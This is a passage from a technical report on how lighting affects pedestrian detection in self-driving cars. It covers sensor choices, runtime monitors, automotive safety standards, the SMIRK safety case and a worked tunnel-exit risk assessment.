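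Event cameras can also fail in the dark, where weak signals combine with noise. In tests on brighter recordings, removing 70% of the events lowered a detector's average precision from 42.7% to 29.9%, and adding light noise to the full signal lowered it to 38.4%. Doing both lowered it to 13.9%.

How much an added sensor helps depends on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. If the vehicle brakes for a radar detection only after the camera confirms it, the radar adds nothing when the camera fails. A test should record each sensor's output separately, count the pedestrians that all of them miss, and repeat some test runs with the camera covered.

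### Tesla, Waymo and the case for cameras alone

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a self-driving car needs lidar and radar. *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), a Chinese commentary critical of Tesla, reports that Tesla's robotaxis use eight cameras, while Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. In Eastland's account, Tesla starts with as little hardware as possible and tries to improve safety with data from millions of cars. Waymo starts with more sensors than it may need and removes some as long as safety doesn't suffer. Its latest system has 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar than the previous one.

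Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, dismissed lidar as a "fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). The argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so images must contain enough information. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, which produces more training data. Musk has also argued that additional sensors can reduce safety, because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

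Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, answered the first argument in a talk reported in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. He accepts that people "can drive with just eyes", but says cameras alone would only approximately match a human driver, and he wants more than that. Lambert's (2026) *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reports that Waymo also rejects the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving, calling it a "false summit".

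On lighting, Waymo has the better argument. Human drivers also miss pedestrians in the dark, so their example doesn't show that vision alone is safe at night. The road tests described earlier found that radar and lidar work about as well at night as by day. Sensors can conflict, and a camera-only car avoids that problem, but only because it has no other sensor to correct the camera when glare hides a person. This doesn't prove that cameras alone can never be safe enough. No public test has compared the two companies' cars with the same pedestrians in the same light, and each company has built its business around its own approach.

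Adding sensors doesn't solve the whole problem. Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026) says that camera-based cars and cars that combine different sensors both fail to recognise unusual situations reliably. A lidar may accurately measure an unlit person lying on the road, but the software still has to treat those measurements as a reason to brake.

### Monitoring the light during driving

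A runtime monitor checks whether the detector is still working in conditions where its results are reliable. Salvi and colleagues built one from readable rules. For each image, their monitor receives the weather, type of road and time of day, together with measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. It compares these values with typical examples learned from 6,127 BDD100K images. Closeness to an example with prototype p and spread σ is

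μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²),

where o stands for the current conditions. The value is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the conditions differ more. A rule attached to each example predicts whether the detector will miss an object.

The monitor learned ten groups of conditions, and its rules marked two as unreliable. One was a city street on a clear night with an average brightness of about 18 out of 255. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the operational design domain. An assessor can read, dispute and test these exclusions, which is much harder to do with a neural network's internal values.

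The monitor was much worse at catching misses in the remaining conditions. The table gives the results for hazardous misses in unfamiliar images, as shares of all images tested.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses left | Needless alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable rules | 0.0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |

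The rule-based monitor raised few needless alarms but caught no hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues explain that the detector was already operating in conditions where it was reliable, which left little to gain. But by their figures, about 41% of the images in those conditions contained a missed object, and the monitor flagged only about 4% of these images. The neural network caught most of the hazards but would have interrupted the drive almost constantly.

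A simpler option is an exposure check, which can count saturated and very dark pixels in each frame and read the camera's exposure time and gain. An engineer could start with the limits that *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* used to sort its images: at least 10% of pixels above 250 for overexposure, or at least 95% below 30 for low light. In that study's simulated tunnel exit, 35% of the pixels were saturated when the ordinary camera's detector missed all three labelled vehicles. Gain at its upper limit is another useful warning.

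Limits applied to the whole image can miss local glare. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers only 0.3% of a 1280 by 960 image, so saturation could hide that person without triggering a limit of 10% saturated pixels. The check should therefore examine the vehicle's path separately. Its limits should also be based on the range of lighting in which the detector was tested, so that an alarm means the vehicle has entered untested light.

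### Why confidence is a poor alarm

Confidence scores can fail to warn of missed objects, because an object for which the network proposed no box has no score. The average score of reported objects can even rise as the detector gets worse. For example, a detector might report five people with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.52, an average of 0.75. At dusk, the first three scores fall slightly, to 0.93, 0.88 and 0.82, and the other two fall below the reporting threshold of 0.5. The detector now misses two people, but the average for the remaining three is 0.88, so a monitor that tracks this average would show an improvement.

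Saving boxes that score below the threshold would reveal those two falling scores, but not a person the detector never boxed. Finding that person requires other evidence, such as a radar or lidar object with no matching camera detection. Another useful warning is a tracked pedestrian who disappears from the detections without leaving the view or passing behind something, but this works only if the detector found the person earlier.

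### Slowing down or handing over

An alarm should make the car slow down enough to stop within its remaining detection distance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car that detects pedestrians at 40 metres can stop in time from about 73 km/h. If glare reduces the distance to 15 metres, the limit falls to about 42 km/h. Sudden braking at a tunnel exit could cause a rear-end collision, so the car should slow down before it reaches the glare, for example by using a map of tunnel exits and the position of the sun to predict it.

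A driver needs a few seconds' warning to take over, and a robotaxi has to slow down or stop somewhere safe. Closing the service at a fixed hour, as Tesla does in Austin, is a cruder form of this precaution. To check a monitor, engineers should measure how long after the bad light begins the alarm goes off, how many misses occur without an alarm, and how many interventions are needless.

### Retesting with unfamiliar light

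A retest must include kinds of light that the engineers did not use to develop the remedy. New images with the same artificial brightening test only whether the detector has learned that effect. A stricter method is to leave one kind of light out of training, test on it, and repeat with a different kind left out each time. For example, an engineer might train on brightening, darkening and shadows, then test on lens flare. This takes one training run per kind of light, but it gives some idea of how the detector will cope with conditions nobody thought to include. Engineers must also test the final version on real recordings from dusk, tunnel exits and lit streets, made with the production camera.

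The engineer should use the same retest to look for pedestrians in daylight whom the old detector found but the new one misses. There may be some even if recall holds steady or rises. The engineer should examine every such miss, especially if the people share something such as pale clothing or a bright background, and calculate whether the vehicle could still have stopped. The engineer should also compare the two detectors' false detections, because a remedy that finds more people at night may cause needless braking in daylight.

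The team should set the detection threshold, the distances and the largest acceptable loss before the retest. If it changes the detector after seeing the results, it needs new recordings for the next retest, because the old ones have become part of the development data.

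## Bringing lighting failures into a safety assessment

Even a detector that passes its retest will miss some pedestrians in some kinds of light, so its developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This usually takes the form of a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The argument depends on the cause of the failure, because separate standards cover faults, weak performance and attacks.

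### Which standard covers a missed pedestrian

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. If low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera and network that are working as designed, there is no malfunction, so a developer could meet every requirement of ISO 26262 and still have this failure.

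ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases such as a detector missing a backlit person in low sun. In its terms, low sun is the triggering condition, and the detector's weakness with backlit people is the functional insufficiency. Together they cause a missed detection, which can make the car brake late. The insufficiency lies in the specification if nobody required the car to cope with low sun, and in performance if the requirement exists but the detector can't meet it.

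Leaving low sun out of the training images could be considered a design mistake, and so a systematic fault under ISO 26262. ISO acknowledges this reading but keeps such gaps separate from systematic faults because the two need different measures. That seems right, since code reviews and hardware diagnostics would not reveal that low-sun images are missing.

| Cause of the missed pedestrian | Standard | Typical response |
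| --- | --- | --- |
| The exposure control jams and the camera delivers black frames | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault, switch to a backup, stop safely |
| Low sun behind the pedestrian, with every component working as designed | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the neural network | Retrain, add a sensor, restrict operation |
| Someone flashes lamps at the car to disturb its detector | ISO/SAE 21434 | Assess the attack, protect the system against it |

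ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates one such threat, an attack that uses flickering light to slow down a car's perception, as a medium risk. An ambulance's flashing lights could produce similar images without any attacker. The same recordings could therefore support both the safety and the cybersecurity assessment, but each needs its own estimate of likelihood. The safety estimate depends on how often the car meets an ambulance, while the cybersecurity estimate depends on how easily someone could carry out the attack.

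*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems that use AI. It adds a method for deriving a network's safety requirements, a life cycle for its datasets, and guidance on building an assurance argument for each project. For lighting, the most useful addition is probably the link between requirements and data. A requirement to detect pedestrians in low sun should lead to a requirement for low-sun images in both the training and test sets. A developer who retrains the network must have it approved again before it returns to the road, so retraining for night means reviewing the evidence for daylight again.

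UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers the safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision, so it would apply to a robotaxi but not to a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's supervised FSD. Its scope includes misleading sensor data and biased training data, according to an extract on GlobalSpec. UL describes the standard's lists of points to consider as incomplete, so a lighting condition that isn't listed could still be dangerous. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for higher levels of automation and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 should complement them.

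Three of the four main standards are due to change:

| Standard | Edition | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Third edition expected |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Second edition at working-draft stage in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | None announced in the listing of the third edition |

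A safety case should therefore name the edition it follows.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 grades hazardous events on three scales, summarised in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

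The three grades determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously developers must guard against faults. Level D is the strictest and A the least strict. Events below A are rated QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality processes are enough. When all three grades are 1 or above, the level in the official lookup table depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

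The grades below are illustrative.

| Missed pedestrian | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised car, ordinary daylight | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Supervised car, sunlit tunnel exit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Same exit, but the sun also dazzles the driver | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Robotaxi at the same exit | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |

Light can affect the controllability grade as well as the detector. A driver who can easily correct the car in daylight may be unable to see a pedestrian when leaving a dark tunnel, just as the camera is overexposed. So a developer should not copy the controllability grade from a daylight analysis.

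A developer can also underestimate exposure by splitting "missed pedestrian" into dusk, low sun, tunnel exits, bridge shadows and headlight glare. Each situation is rare and may get a QM rating, even though together they occur every day. An assessor should check the rating for the combined hazard.

### Hazards from components with no integrity rating

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that a component with a QM rating can still cause a hazard under ISO 21448. In their example, a driver-assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits something.

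In their ISO 26262 analysis, the event has grades of S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which give a QM rating. The analysis requires no safe state because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the remaining risk needs further assessment because the severity and controllability grades are both above zero. This first decision doesn't consider exposure, so an event can't be excluded just because it is rare.

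The argument is sound, because an integrity rating concerns protection against faults. A camera and network could never have a fault and still miss every pedestrian at a certain tunnel exit. But the example shows only that such a hazard is possible, because Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptable limit.

The main objection is the amount of work. The QM rating lets developers concentrate on the parts that matter most, and fully analyzing every QM component would remove much of that benefit. For lighting, a developer could limit the extra work to components whose output can delay or prevent braking. These would include the detector, the exposure control and the tracker, but not the software that displays the camera image to passengers.

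### Two meanings of "functional safety"

Some writers use "functional safety" to mean more than protection against faults. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes functional safety assessments as a way to ensure that a system is reliable and safe in its real environment, which would include low sun. Pavlitska and colleagues apply the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to the limitations of neural networks, including failing to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions. Even the ISO working group revising ISO 21448 is named "Functional safety", according to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN.

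This wider use has practical advantages. A pedestrian suffers the same injury whether the camera jammed or the sun was low, so one analysis of "late braking for a pedestrian" can cover both causes. If each standard has a separate team, both teams may overlook a failure such as a slow exposure controller, because one considers it a design choice and the other a hardware matter.

Using "functional safety" in the wider sense can falsely reassure people. A buyer who reads that a camera system has a functional safety certificate under ISO 26262 may conclude that it works at dusk, which the certificate doesn't cover. ISO 21448 distinguishes functional safety from the safety of the intended functionality and calls the two complementary. The narrow sense is better in a safety case, where a misunderstanding could hide a missing test. Developers can still analyse the hazard once, for all causes, and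 then record which standard covers each cause.

### The SMIRK safety case

Few manufacturers publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the neural-network part of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar calculates that an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5s detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, called the safety cage, rejects detections that look too different from the training images. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

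SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its safety case therefore excludes dusk, low sun and tunnel exits. Excluding these conditions is a legitimate way to deal with lighting failures, as long as something stops the system from operating outside its domain.

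An early version of the safety cage examined the whole image and gave promising results in detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not reliably reject cones and other simple shapes, which took up too little of the image, so Borg and colleagues changed it to examine only the area around each detection. No component in the published architecture is designed to detect nightfall, so a real car would need a separate check for it.

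Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. The table gives the results for the detector alone and with the safety cage.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
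| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The written requirement in the last row is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the test allowed 3%. With the safety cage, 2.3% failed, so SMIRK passed the test but did not meet the written requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system satisfies all requirements and do not explain why the two limits differ.

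The safety cage removed nearly all false detections, but it raised the number of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, 92% of the additional misses were of male pedestrians. The only man in these images was a road worker, and the safety cage probably rejected him because his clothes were unfamiliar. It might also reject a pedestrian in unfamiliar light. SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, so one wrong rejection could last for the whole approach. For a lighting test, it would be better to count failed approaches than failed sequences.

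In 25 simulated braking tests with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two tests, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. These results are good for the stated conditions but provide almost no evidence about changing light. The 208,884 images come from fewer than 2,000 scenarios with the same sun, and Borg and colleagues report that the scenes hardly varied apart from moving clouds.

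### What failure-free trials prove

The sample-size formula for brightness sweeps also applies to test drives. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 100 trials, that is 2.95%. A detector that fails 1% of the time would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100. If its developers could run the 100-trial test three times and report only the best result, that chance would rise to 75%, so a safety case has to include every test they ran.

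The bound rises quickly when there are failures.

| Failures in 100 trials | Measured failure rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 3% | 7.6% |

The trials also have to be independent. If 100 approaches took place at ten tunnels, and whether the detector fails depends only on the tunnel, the test contains only ten independent results and the bound is 26%.

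Salvi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the measured rate of misses. With 95% confidence, it is

Δ = 1.96 · √(γ(1 − γ) / n),

where γ is the measured rate and n the number of images. For 5 misses in 100 images, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. But if there are no misses, γ is zero and so is the margin, which would suggest that the detector never fails. For a failure-free test, an assessor should use 3/n instead.

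A safety case may need to show rates far lower than such tests can. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptance limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take about three million kilometres without an event, all driven in the relevant light. Developers therefore also need other evidence, such as measurements of how much time or distance the car had to spare.

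### A pedestrian at a tunnel exit

The following example, with invented figures, works through the assessment of one lighting failure. A driverless car leaves a city tunnel at 50 km/h on a sunny day, 40 metres before a pedestrian crossing. The hazard is that the car brakes too late for someone on the crossing. The triggering condition is the sudden change from dark to bright, and the functional insufficiency is that the detector can't find people in overexposed frames. Because the hazard is rated S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

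With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 20.2 metres to stop. The team adds a safety margin of 5 metres, so the tracker must report the pedestrian by the time the car is about 25 metres away, which is 1.06 seconds after it leaves the tunnel. The camera delivers 10 frames per second, and the tracker reports a new object only after three detections in a row. The detector may therefore miss at most eight frames in a row after the exit, because a ninth miss would delay the third detection from 1.0 to 1.1 seconds.

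The team first measures how long the camera's exposure takes to settle, then replays recordings with the wrong exposure to find cases the detector handles poorly. Finally, it drives towards dummies in dark and pale clothes 100 times at each of two speeds, on different days and with the sun at different heights.

| | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance needed to stop | 20.2 m | 8.3 m |
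| Time allowed from exit to report | 1.1 s | 3.2 s |
| Longest measured time | 1.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Approaches over the limit | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 95% upper bound on failures | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Smallest stopping margin | −1.1 m | 20.0 m |

The car fails at 50 km/h. In the worst approach, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. All three late reports involved a pale coat in front of a sunlit wall, which suggests saturation.

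The result at 30 km/h is better, but the failure-free trials are not enough to accept it. If the fleet met a pedestrian at this exit in bright sun twice a day, or 730 times a year, a failure rate of 3% would mean 22 late reports a year. If the team had decided to accept one late report in ten years, it would need about 22,000 failure-free approaches to prove that rate directly.

The longest measured time is stronger evidence. It was less than half the time allowed, and if the time the exposure took to settle explains nearly all of it, a report after more than 3.2 seconds would need some other cause. The team can check this explanation by comparing the settling time with the detection delay in every approach. If some delays last long after the exposure has settled, the explanation is wrong and the argument fails.

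The remaining risk is greatest for people closer to the tunnel than the crossing is. At 30 km/h, the car travels 11.7 metres in 1.4 seconds and then needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it can't reliably stop for anyone within 20 metres of the exit. The tests may also omit other triggering conditions, such as sun reflecting off a wet road or a white van. ISO 21448 includes monitoring after release partly for this reason.

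A reasonable assessor would reject operation at 50 km/h and accept 30 km/h on three conditions. The car must slow down before it leaves the tunnel. Barriers must keep people out of the first 20 metres. The fleet operator must log the detection delay for every pedestrian and suspend the route in bright sun if a delay exceeds 2 seconds. The approval applies only to this tunnel, camera and detector version. At an exit with an open pavement beside it, the same car would need to drive more slowly or have a radar that can detect pedestrians by itself.

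### Should there be a numerical tolerance for light?

None of these standards limits how much a detector's performance may fall when the light changes, so the developer has to choose a limit and justify it. ISO/PAS 8800 explains that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) said the first edition of UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria or acceptable risk levels.

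Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for deciding whether a system's risk is acceptable. For example, the system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces, its benefits should outweigh any new risks, or the developer should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. None of these principles directly gives a limit on the number of frames in which a detector may miss an object at dusk.

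SMIRK shows why a public limit would be useful. Borg and colleagues took its 93% target from a worked example in the guideline they followed, and checked that it suited their system. Its limit for missed sequences is 1% in one place and 3% in another. A fixed outside limit would have exposed this difference. It would also let buyers compare detectors and prevent developers from choosing the limit after seeing the results.

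But a limit defined in pixel values would work poorly. Suppose a standard required detectors to lose no more than 1% of pedestrians at any gain from 0.9 to 1.1. A gain of 1.1 corresponds to about 23% more light for finished images with the common tone curve, but only 10% more for raw sensor values, so the test would be easier for a manufacturer that used raw values. Developers could also train for exactly that range, or meet the limit by lowering the detection threshold and accepting more false detections. The same loss of detections also matters less in a shuttle at 15 km/h than in a car at 100 km/h.

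The limits in a requirement can also be inconsistent. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues' paper, the software that checks whether the car is within its operating area must be right at least 99% of the time by day and night, with no more than one false result in ten hours. At five results per second, the software produces 180,000 results in ten hours, so the first limit allows 1,800 wrong results. If each of these counts as a false result, the second limit is 1,800 times stricter than the first.

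A better standard would specify the light and the driving task instead of the pixel values. It could set the light level in lux, the height of the sun and the change in brightness at a tunnel exit, and require the car to stop for a pedestrian from a stated speed with a minimum distance to spare. Euro NCAP already tests complete cars at 1 lux, so this approach is practical. The standard should also require developers to report the detection distance, the longest run of misses and the number of false detections, because a car can pass by using its radar even when its camera misses the pedestrian.
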